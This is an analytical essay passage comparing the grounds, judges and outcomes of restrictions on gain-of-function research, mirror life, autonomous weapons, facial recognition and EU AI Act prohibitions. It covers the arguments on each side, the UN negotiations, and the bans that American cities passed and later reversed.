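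The 2026 policy resembles the drink-driving ban. Its opening paragraph says that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance" because the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks. The ban therefore rests on a comparison of risks and benefits, although its wording sounds like a moral absolute. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, similarly describes the banned work as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". Someone who accepted this reasoning would have to change their mind if the benefits grew or the risks shrank enough.

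Officials have offered other reasons, but none is clearly categorical. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised that taxpayers' money would never support such research. An objection to public funding would still allow private funding, but the government wants the research to stop worldwide, whoever pays. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, warned that work with biological agents can carry "inherent risk" even with strong safeguards (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). If he is right, better containment may never be enough, but a sufficiently valuable experiment could still justify a small unavoidable risk.

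The prohibition is less absolute than it looks, because reviewers must judge whether an experiment could do serious harm to society before they can decide whether it is banned. Under a footnote, they should also weigh that harm against any contribution to vaccines and treatments. Fouchier and Lipsitch could therefore both accept the prohibition as written and still disagree about whether it covers the ferret experiments.

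The policy sets no condition for lifting the prohibition. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but it specifies no finding that would require them to relax it. The suspension of existing projects ends once the guidance and the review body are in place. After that, a scientist can get a project approved by changing it until it falls outside the definition. A future president could also replace the whole policy as abruptly as President Trump replaced the last one, whereas lifting the whaling moratorium takes three quarters of the votes at an international meeting.

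### Criticism from both directions

Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls on this research, but he does not know whether the new policy provides them. He told Science, as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), that the result could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply the policy. It could be too permissive because scientists make the first judgement about their own experiments, and a vague definition leaves them room to decide that the ban doesn't apply. The review body may audit up to a quarter of these decisions each year, so most would go unchecked.

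The same vagueness could make the policy too restrictive by frightening careful researchers. A laboratory that receives $1 million a year could lose $5 million if officials later disagreed with its judgement, so it may drop a borderline experiment that the review body would have approved. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. The paused tuberculosis projects give her view some support. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden catastrophe that the policy's supporters fear.

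Microbiologists have mostly argued that the government should reduce the risk and let the research continue. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology wants the government to be "investing in facilities and training". This is a natural answer to a readiness objection, but it will persuade only people who believe training can make p small enough. Infection-control specialists are divided. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, quotes a hospital infection-control director who thinks the ban undermines "our primary defense" against new diseases, and a nursing consultant who sees it as a reasonable emphasis on safety.

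In August 2026 the NIH proposed a more gradual approach to other hazardous work, in a draft policy that would replace the rules that grew out of the Asilomar conference (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft covers all research with biological hazards and matches oversight to risk, so a laboratory could face lighter controls as evidence of safety accumulated.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things almost always use only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 specialists thought one was at least a decade away.

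In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria might be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop them. The scientists urged that no one create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts to create them. Some of the 38 had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her project.

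This was a readiness objection with an explicit exit condition, and it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. Unlike with cloning or heritable editing, researchers could gather some of the safety evidence without doing what was forbidden. They can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Those tests might confirm the danger, but it would be difficult to prove from them that a whole organism was safe, so the condition may be very hard to meet in practice.

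Obeying the call also meant giving up unusually little, because no company was selling mirror bacteria and no patient was waiting for them. Mirror molecules are more useful, because the body breaks them down slowly and they might make long-lasting drugs, and scientists have since disagreed about how close research should come to creating a mirror cell. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. 虎嗅网 noted that by September 2026 no government had passed a law against the research, and that some scientists opposed a ban at this stage.

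The US policy includes the scientists' conclusion but not their condition for lifting the restriction. Strong evidence of safety might still matter, since a mirror organism that could not cause serious harm would arguably fall outside the definition of banned research. But the scientists' call specifies what kind of evidence would be needed, whereas under the footnote a researcher would have to work that out herself and then persuade the review body.

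### Grounds, judges and outcomes

Every restriction on gain-of-function research has rested on its risks, from accidents and from misuse. So did the call not to build mirror life.

The flu researchers planned to resume after 60 days of discussion, and the government promised in 2014 to end its pause once it had a risk assessment and a new policy. The 2025 suspension was to last at least until another policy was in operation. Only the mirror-life scientists asked for evidence of safety itself. The 2026 prohibition includes no condition for lifting it.

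In 2013, researchers decided for themselves when to end their pause. Since then, the government has set the conditions and decided whether it has met them, with advice from outside experts. The new review body will judge individual projects, but it cannot lift the prohibition.

The halts of 2012 and 2014 ended because scientists and officials had completed the steps they promised, even though estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of millions. The 2025 suspension has continued because officials missed their deadlines. Suspicion about the origin of COVID-19 helped produce the prohibition, which a new president could end. Mirror life has not been built, mainly because nobody yet knows how to do it.

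The defenders of these restrictions consistently argued that the risks exceeded the benefits, and never adopted a categorical ground. After the pandemic, they put more weight on national security and foreign laboratories. They changed the rule from a temporary pause to case-by-case review and then to a prohibition, without any new measurement of how likely an accident is.

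## Autonomous weapons: the arguments and the negotiations

Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human decision. Opponents of these weapons, unlike most critics of gain-of-function research, have argued both that machines make too many mistakes and that no machine should decide to kill. Governments have discussed restricting these weapons at the United Nations since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

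### Can a machine obey the laws of war?

The laws of war forbid soldiers to target civilians. They also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The readiness objection is that machines cannot yet follow either rule.

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, summarises the problems with autonomous weapons that the roboticist Noel Sharkey raised in 2012. He argued that sensors could detect people but could not reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who was wounded or surrendering. Programmers had no definition of a civilian precise enough to put into code. A robot would also fail to recognise that some armed men were burying their dead, or that someone had forced a child to carry a rifle.

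The definition is difficult because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross (ICRC) guidance, someone who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part, but someone who drives the same crates from a factory to a port is not, even though the truck would look the same on camera.

High accuracy may still be inadequate. Suppose a weapon classifies 99% of people correctly and searches a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. It will flag 99 fighters and 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so half of the people it attacks will be civilians. If 9,900 of the people were fighters, only about 1 in 9,800 of those it attacked would be a civilian. An exit condition based on accuracy would therefore have to specify where armies could use the weapon.

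Noel Sharkey also distinguished an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. Software might be able to solve the easy one, such as choosing the bomb that would kill the fewest children at a school near the target. The hard one is deciding whether the target is worth attacking at all. Human commanders have no agreed formula for that decision either, so it is unclear what standard a machine would have to meet.

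The American roboticist Ronald Arkin replied that critics should compare machines with real soldiers, who get frightened and angry. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. A robot can wait for the enemy to fire first, because nobody on its side dies if it is hit, and it won't take revenge for dead comrades. Arkin thought machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. He supported a moratorium until they did, but not a permanent ban.

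Some of these benefits do not require autonomy, since a drone with a pilot in another country can also wait for the enemy to fire first. Fewer deaths in each battle might not mean fewer deaths overall. Sharkey cites Guglielmo Tamburrini's argument that governments may start wars more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in an average war from 10,000 to 5,000 but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

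Sharkey doubts that machines will ever comply with the law, because she thinks they would need empathy and a real understanding of human social behaviour. If she is right, the readiness objection will never lapse, although it still depends on what machines can do. She wrote before most of the recent progress in AI, and that progress makes it riskier to predict that machines will never understand a social situation.

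### The arguments from dignity and right reasons

Peter Asaro and the South African lawyer Christof Heyns argued that autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. On their view, killing a person is justified only if someone who understands what it means to take a life has decided that this particular death is warranted. A machine compares sensor readings with a target profile and does not understand that a matching object is alive. The commander who activated it understands what killing means, but did not consider this particular victim. Nobody has made the necessary decision, so the death is arbitrary even if the victim was a lawful target.

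Heyns added that a victim cannot appeal to a machine's humanity. He thought the weapons also compromise the dignity of the people on whose behalf they kill, who lose the chance to make a moral decision. Asaro also made a legal argument. The laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, need soldiers to interpret them, so he thought those laws already implicitly require a human to apply them.

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave a different argument, based on a person's reasons for killing. A soldier might kill only legitimate targets in a just war, but do so because he enjoys killing. He breaks no rule, yet his commander has a moral reason to send someone else, because the soldier acts for the wrong reasons. A machine does not act for reasons, so it cannot act for the right ones either. The philosophers concluded that there is a similar moral reason not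 to send the machine.

This argument needs no definition of dignity, but it depends on treating the machine like a soldier. A critic could reply that a machine has no motive, unlike a sadist, who has a bad one. That would make the machine more like a rifle, and the reasons that matter would be the commander's.

### Objections to the categorical arguments

Artillery shells and cruise missiles do not recognise their victims either. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that a person chose the target before firing the shell, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own. But gunners often fire at map coordinates without knowing who is there. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to attack tanks in one valley for one hour may know more about what it will hit. The difference seems to be one of degree, in how specific the human decision was.

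Landmines are a harder case for the dignity argument, since nobody chooses their individual victims. Anyone who accepts the argument should probably condemn landmines for the same reason. Sharkey's view is close to this, since she thinks autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways but that other weapons and technologies do too.

Critics also complain that nobody agrees on what dignity means. The political scientists Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, reply that "civilian" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and the laws of war depend on them. Courts have also applied dignity to real cases. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the law treated the passengers as objects. But the court found that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their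 dignity, so its reasoning would not obviously protect an enemy soldier from an autonomous weapon.

Potential victims may care more about how often mistakes are made than about whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill two. Most residents would presumably choose the autonomous weapons, and it seems odd to protect their dignity by sending soldiers who would kill eight more of them.

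Rosert and Sauer answer by giving more weight to the effect on the society that does the killing. They fear that if no soldier has to bear the burden of having killed, the public will lose touch with humanitarian norms. This is partly a prediction, so evidence could count against it. Other defenders may insist that people have a right not to die by a machine's decision, whatever those people would prefer. Someone who insisted on this with eight lives at stake but gave way with 8,000 at stake would hold a mixed objection.

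### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Some object that nobody could justly be blamed for a machine's mistake, since the commander did not choose the victims and the programmers may not have foreseen the situation. This can be a readiness objection or a categorical one. If the problem is a gap in the law, legislators could make commanders liable for whatever their weapons do, and engineers could make the weapons record how they selected each target. Someone who would accept autonomous weapons after these changes has a readiness objection about institutions. Another objector might say that punishing a commander for a strike she could not have foreseen is scapegoating, and that nobody should kill by a method that leaves no one truly to blame for a wrongful death. That objection is categorical, because new liability rules would not resolve it. According to Sharkey, Heyns thought the weapons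 would violate the right to life partly because they would still make errors for which nobody was accountable.

### Putting dignity first

Rosert and Sauer think campaigners have relied too much on the danger to civilians. Campaigners won treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by showing that these weapons kill civilians indiscriminately, then used the same argument against autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer agree that current machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, but warn that this argument has a "possible expiration date". If engineers fix the problem, the argument would no longer support a ban. Until then, campaigners have to keep arguing about what future software might do.

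Governments could also accept the argument but restrict the weapons instead of banning them, for example by allowing them only on the high seas, where there are few civilians. Rosert and Sauer find the argument morally troubling because it implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe.

Rosert and Sauer advise campaigners to put human dignity first. On this view, people must always make the decision to kill, whoever the victim is, so better targeting does not answer the objection. They also expect the dignity argument to win more public support, since they think most people's opposition is visceral and has little to do with law. They would still use "whatever valid argument there is", including the danger to civilians.

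The argument from dignity faces a difficulty because governments negotiate on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on the laws of war, in which dignity is not a central idea. Rosert and Sauer reply that campaigners can also appeal to the UN General Assembly. They thought the talks would probably leave the Convention anyway, as the talks on landmines and cluster munitions had.

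Sharkey grants that an appeal to dignity could help a campaign, but she advises against relying on it alone because the word is ambiguous and other weapons offend dignity too. An argument from dignity alone would also justify only a narrow ban. It has little force against a weapon designed to attack radars, even one that often hits ambulances by mistake, so campaigners who had dropped the argument about civilians would find it hard to object to that weapon.

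### The first proposals

In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It argued mainly that autonomous weapons could not apply the laws of war, would lack compassion and would leave nobody accountable for unlawful deaths. Yet it called for a pre-emptive ban with no condition for lifting it. Justifying such a ban requires either a categorical objection or confidence that machines will never improve enough.

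Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. It permits autonomous weapons that pass its tests, although some people describe it as a ban. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most new systems before development and again before use, although the department can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive is a readiness restriction, and the department that wants the weapons decides whether they are ready. The Biden administration updated it in 2023 but kept this approach.

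In 2013 Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked every country to adopt a moratorium on testing, producing and using autonomous weapons until governments agreed on an international framework. His condition for lifting the moratoria was therefore procedural, even though he also thought that killing by machine might offend dignity, and a framework permitting such killing would not remove that objection. No major military power adopted a moratorium.

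In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and all those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting their targets, where and for how long they could operate, and the number of attacks, and requiring that a human be able to intervene. It based the proposed ban on weapons that target people partly on ethics and partly on the laws of war.

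By August 2026 the ICRC was defending that ban almost entirely by citing risks. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC said it was hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also warned that police might use the weapons and that terrorists might acquire them. It wanted to limit autonomous weapons outside the ban to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the status of other targets can change. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

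Rosert and Sauer advised the reverse. The ICRC still mentioned ethical concerns, so it may have chosen its arguments to suit a treaty about the laws of war.

### The ground in the negotiating text

In 2023 the Convention's members asked a group of government experts to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 18 December 2025) does not mention dignity. It prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). A weapon that improved enough would fall outside this prohibition without any amendment to the text.

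The rolling text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but as a way to ensure that attacks are legal. This reason for keeping a human involved would weaken if a machine obeyed the law better without one. A few clauses contain traces of the categorical objection. One requires "due regard for ethical considerations", another states that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and a third repeats an old formula that protects civilians and combatants under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

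Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, complained that the negotiators had not addressed weapons that target people. The coalition warned in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that the growing focus on legal compliance might obscure the broader importance of human control. It still wanted governments to negotiate from the text, and more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

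The expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats pushed through deletions on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises a Washington Post investigation of the changes. The deleted clauses required the weapons to be predictable and reliable, their users to consider ethics, and a human to review AI-identified targets before a strike. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

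Several of those clauses resembled parts of the Pentagon's directive, which was also under revision. In June President Trump had ordered a new version within 90 days, but 谭 reported that the government had not published one by late September. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had already treated the Pentagon's February rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

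Russia defended its position at a preparatory meeting the week after the expert group finished. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and said that the weapons could significantly reduce harm. He accepted that humans must control them, but wanted each country to decide how. His argument resembles Arkin's reply to the readiness objection, except that Arkin wanted a moratorium until machines had been shown to perform well enough.

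### The outcome of November 2026

At the Convention's review conference in Geneva, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most participating governments thought the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. In September, Britain and China had welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could win general agreement, but neither called for a treaty.

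The Convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for the pro-treaty campaign group Lex International, describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about 2:00 on the Saturday morning, the draft called for governments to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the draft had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

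The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

If all 98 of those states belong to the Convention, they make up 77% of its 128 members. That would satisfy even the three-quarters rule for changing the whaling moratorium. Both voting rules favour the status quo, which was a ban at the International Whaling Commission and is the absence of a ban for autonomous weapons.

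Stop Killer Robots points out that a majority of the Convention's members can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, which would be a way around the consensus rule. But a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and those developing the most advanced weapons might stay out.

Neither kind of objection had much success in the talks. The experts' agreed text never included the ban on targeting people, and the United States and Russia also removed clauses on predictability and reliability, which address the readiness objection. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, which, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop the weapons. A restriction based on dignity would have faced the same veto.

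### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995, members of the same Convention banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Its fourth protocol prohibits countries from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese company had already offered such a weapon for sale, and the United States had been developing others.

Campaigners against blinding lasers argued that it was cruel to blind soldiers for life. A more accurate laser would not answer that objection, since it would blind more people. The objection was close to categorical, although the legal rule against unnecessary suffering requires weighing an injury against the military advantage. Governments have broadly respected the ban for three decades.

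They gave up little by accepting it, however. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate use. Autonomy is much more valuable, partly because an autonomous drone can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. It is also harder to police, because a blinding laser is a distinct device, whereas a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, and an inspector might see no difference from the outside.

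It is also too late to ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses them. Rosert and Sauer gave the Israeli Harpy as an example of a system that already existed in 2019. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. Stop Killer Robots reports that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield in Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

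### Grounds, judges and outcomes

Opponents of autonomous weapons have raised both readiness and categorical objections, but Directive 3000.09 and the negotiating text are based almost entirely on reliability and compliance with the laws of war. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, is based on the cruelty of the injury they cause.

Under the directive, a weapon must pass tests and, in most cases, a senior review. The moratorium Heyns proposed would have ended once governments agreed on a framework. The prohibitions in the negotiating text would no longer cover a weapon that could comply with the law. Neither the campaigners' proposed ban on targeting people nor the laser protocol includes conditions for lifting it.

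The Pentagon judges its own weapons. Under the negotiating text, each government would do the same through its own legal reviews.

No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons, because they are militarily valuable and the Convention requires consensus. The laser ban has survived partly because armies had little to gain by breaking it.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons now appeal to human dignity as well as the protection of civilians. The ICRC has kept its proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but has shifted its emphasis from ethics towards the risk of unlawful attacks.

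## Laws that limit uses of AI: facial recognition and the EU's prohibited practices

American cities and the European Union have passed laws limiting facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces. Some opponents argue that the software makes too many mistakes, especially with women and people of colour. Others argue that governments should not use it to identify people in public, even if it made no mistakes. Several American restrictions have since loosened, while the EU has postponed its rules for risky AI systems and added to its list of banned ones.

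### Errors that differ by race and sex

When police search for a face, the software gives each photo in a database a similarity score, and any photo that scores above a set threshold counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more people who are in the database. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold and that police should set a higher one.

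Also in 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Identifying a person is a different task, but in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the accuracy of most identification algorithms also varied between demographic groups. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

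Better photographs solve only part of this problem. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can make software miss dark-skinned people more often, but that false match rates differ between groups even when the photos are good. These rates can differ when developers train an algorithm on too few faces from one group.

The best facial recognition algorithms now make few mistakes in tests. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) describes one from NEC that missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold that allowed a false match in 1 of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells the technology, announced that its errors in one NIST border test had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

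Some facial recognition products still produce false matches far more often for some demographic groups than for others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which false matches were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women. In another example the gap was no more than threefold. Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the test database, which contained over three times as many East Asian women as East European women and so offered more chances of a false match. But the database contained fewer West African women than East European women, and in one NIST example false matches were still about 19 times as common for West African women.

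A regulator could answer this objection by approving only algorithms that perform well for every group, but the police who use them could still make mistakes. *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) describes police who had no photo of a suspect and searched with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson, because witnesses' descriptions resembled him. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for robbery after a false match and held him for almost 30 hours. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

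As with autonomous weapons, even a low error rate can mean many mistakes. Cameras that wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 people would raise about 50 false alarms in a crowd of 50,000.

### The objection to accurate facial recognition

Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, want a complete ban on police use of facial recognition. They argue that problems would remain even if the technology became 100% accurate, and that it might become more dangerous because officials would find it irresistible. People might stay away from protests or places of worship for fear of ending up on a watchlist. Police can also photograph faces from a distance and in large numbers, which they cannot do with fingerprints. According to a government figure that Selinger and Hartzog cite, the FBI could search about 640 million photos but had only 145 million fingerprint records.

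Williams shares this objection. He has said that even if the technology becomes accurate, he does not want his daughters' faces in a government database. The Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded, similarly warns in *Facial Recognition Technology* that the risks to civil liberties increase with accuracy. This harm comes from a system that works, so the inequality b > p × L, which counts only the harm from failures, leaves it out.

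This argument is still largely a prediction about how governments will behave, and strict warrant requirements might prevent the outcome it predicts. Hartzog replies in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even harmless uses accustom people to the technology, and that weak laws then make mass surveillance nearly inevitable. A country that used facial recognition under tight controls for decades without developing mass surveillance would be evidence against his claim.

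His appeal to "obscurity" is closer to a categorical objection. People in a crowd have usually been able to assume that most others there do not know who they are. Automatic identification removes this obscurity even if the police never misuse the results, so neither better software nor better-behaved officials would restore it.

### American bans and reversals

By August 2020, according to Selinger and Hartzog, 13 American cities and towns had banned government use of facial recognition. San Francisco was the first, in May 2019. The city declared in its ordinance that the danger to civil liberties substantially outweighed the claimed benefits, and that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. These reasons combined both kinds of objection, and the ordinance set no accuracy standard that would end the ban.

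San Francisco's ban remains in force, though the city has made exceptions and may have broken it. Officials had forgotten that city-issued iPhones unlock by scanning the user's face, so in December 2019 the supervisors voted to allow face unlocking, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco officials revise ban, forget government devices have in-built facial recognition*. In 2024 voters let police use drones and street cameras more freely. Later that year the nonprofit Secure Justice sued the city for violating its surveillance rules, including the ban. The suit alleges that police asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*. The Voice of San Francisco describes the case as ongoing.

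Virginia's restriction was much shorter. In 2021 the state barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. In April 2022, less than a year after the restriction took effect, Virginia enacted a law authorising its use. Majorities of both parties supported the law, according to *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), published by the Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell the technology.

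The Code of Virginia now allows only algorithms that have achieved at least 98% "true positives" in a relevant NIST test, with minimal differences by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. A true positive means the software found a person who was in the database, so the standard limits missed matches but not the false matches that lead to wrongful arrests. Software that listed 20 candidates for every search could score well, yet give police 20 wrong names whenever the suspect was not in the database. The law partly guards against this by requiring police to have other evidence before they apply for a warrant (Insurance Journal, *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology*, 2022).

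Few Virginia police departments have acted on their new permission to use facial recognition. None reported using it in 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). In the agency's survey, 3 of 154 police departments said that they had used it. The most common reasons for not considering it were a lack of money and never having thought of it. Only eight departments mentioned difficulty complying with the rules. The duty to publish data on its use was due to expire on 1 July 2026, but the permission to use it has no end date.

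New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials (The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request searches when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition*, 2022). The ACLU of Louisiana complained that police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted they had no evidence that this would reduce violence (*ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance*).

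From early 2023 to April 2025, without the council's knowledge, New Orleans police received live facial recognition alerts from more than 200 cameras run by a private nonprofit, Project NOLA. At least 34 arrests followed, and police reported none of them to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. The council considered authorising live use, but council member Oliver Thomas withdrew the proposal in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said the proposal needed further study (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025).

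In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to police for one year, hoping this would give Congress time to write rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the halt "until further notice", as The Star's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported. In January 2024, after the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project with Amazon's Rekognition software, Amazon denied that it had relaxed the halt. Microsoft set no end date and promised from the start not to sell the technology to police until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

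### Why the restrictions loosened

Improved accuracy does not explain when Virginia and New Orleans changed their laws. The best algorithms could already find more than 98% of people in NIST's tests when Virginia passed its restriction. The accuracy standard gave legislators a way to justify lifting the restriction, but they could have set the same standard a year earlier.

Concern about crime is a better explanation, at least in New Orleans. Mayor LaToya Cantrell welcomed the 2022 vote as a step towards "greater public safety" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022). In terms of the inequality, officials believed that the benefit, b, had risen, whatever had happened to p. By 2024 the city had fewer than half as many murders as in 2022, but the council did not restore the ban, so the restriction stayed lifted after the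 rise in b had passed.

Lobbying probably contributed too. Reuters reported in May 2022 that rising crime and increased lobbying by developers were threatening bans. The two effects are hard to separate, since companies can more easily sell a policing tool when voters are worried about crime.

A restriction can also end without anyone making a new case against it. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras had a sunset clause and expired on 1 January 2023 because legislators did not renew it. San Francisco's ban has no expiry date, so it stayed in force while the city's voters were giving police more surveillance powers.

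### Two lists in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits some uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk. The practices prohibited by Article 5 include rating people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring workers' emotions. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet requirements for accuracy, training data quality and human oversight, among other things.

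Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits police from using facial recognition to identify people in public in real time, with exceptions, but the Act classifies later searches of recorded footage as high-risk rather than prohibited. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live identification completely, but national governments secured exceptions. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In urgent cases police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

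The prohibition rests on a mixed objection, because these exceptions allow live identification when the stakes are high enough. The Act's preamble gives both categorical and readiness reasons for it. Live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from protesting, and its errors can lead to discrimination by race, sex or age. The preamble's reasons for restricting emotion recognition include its doubtful scientific basis and employers' excessive power over workers. Better science would address the first concern but not the second.

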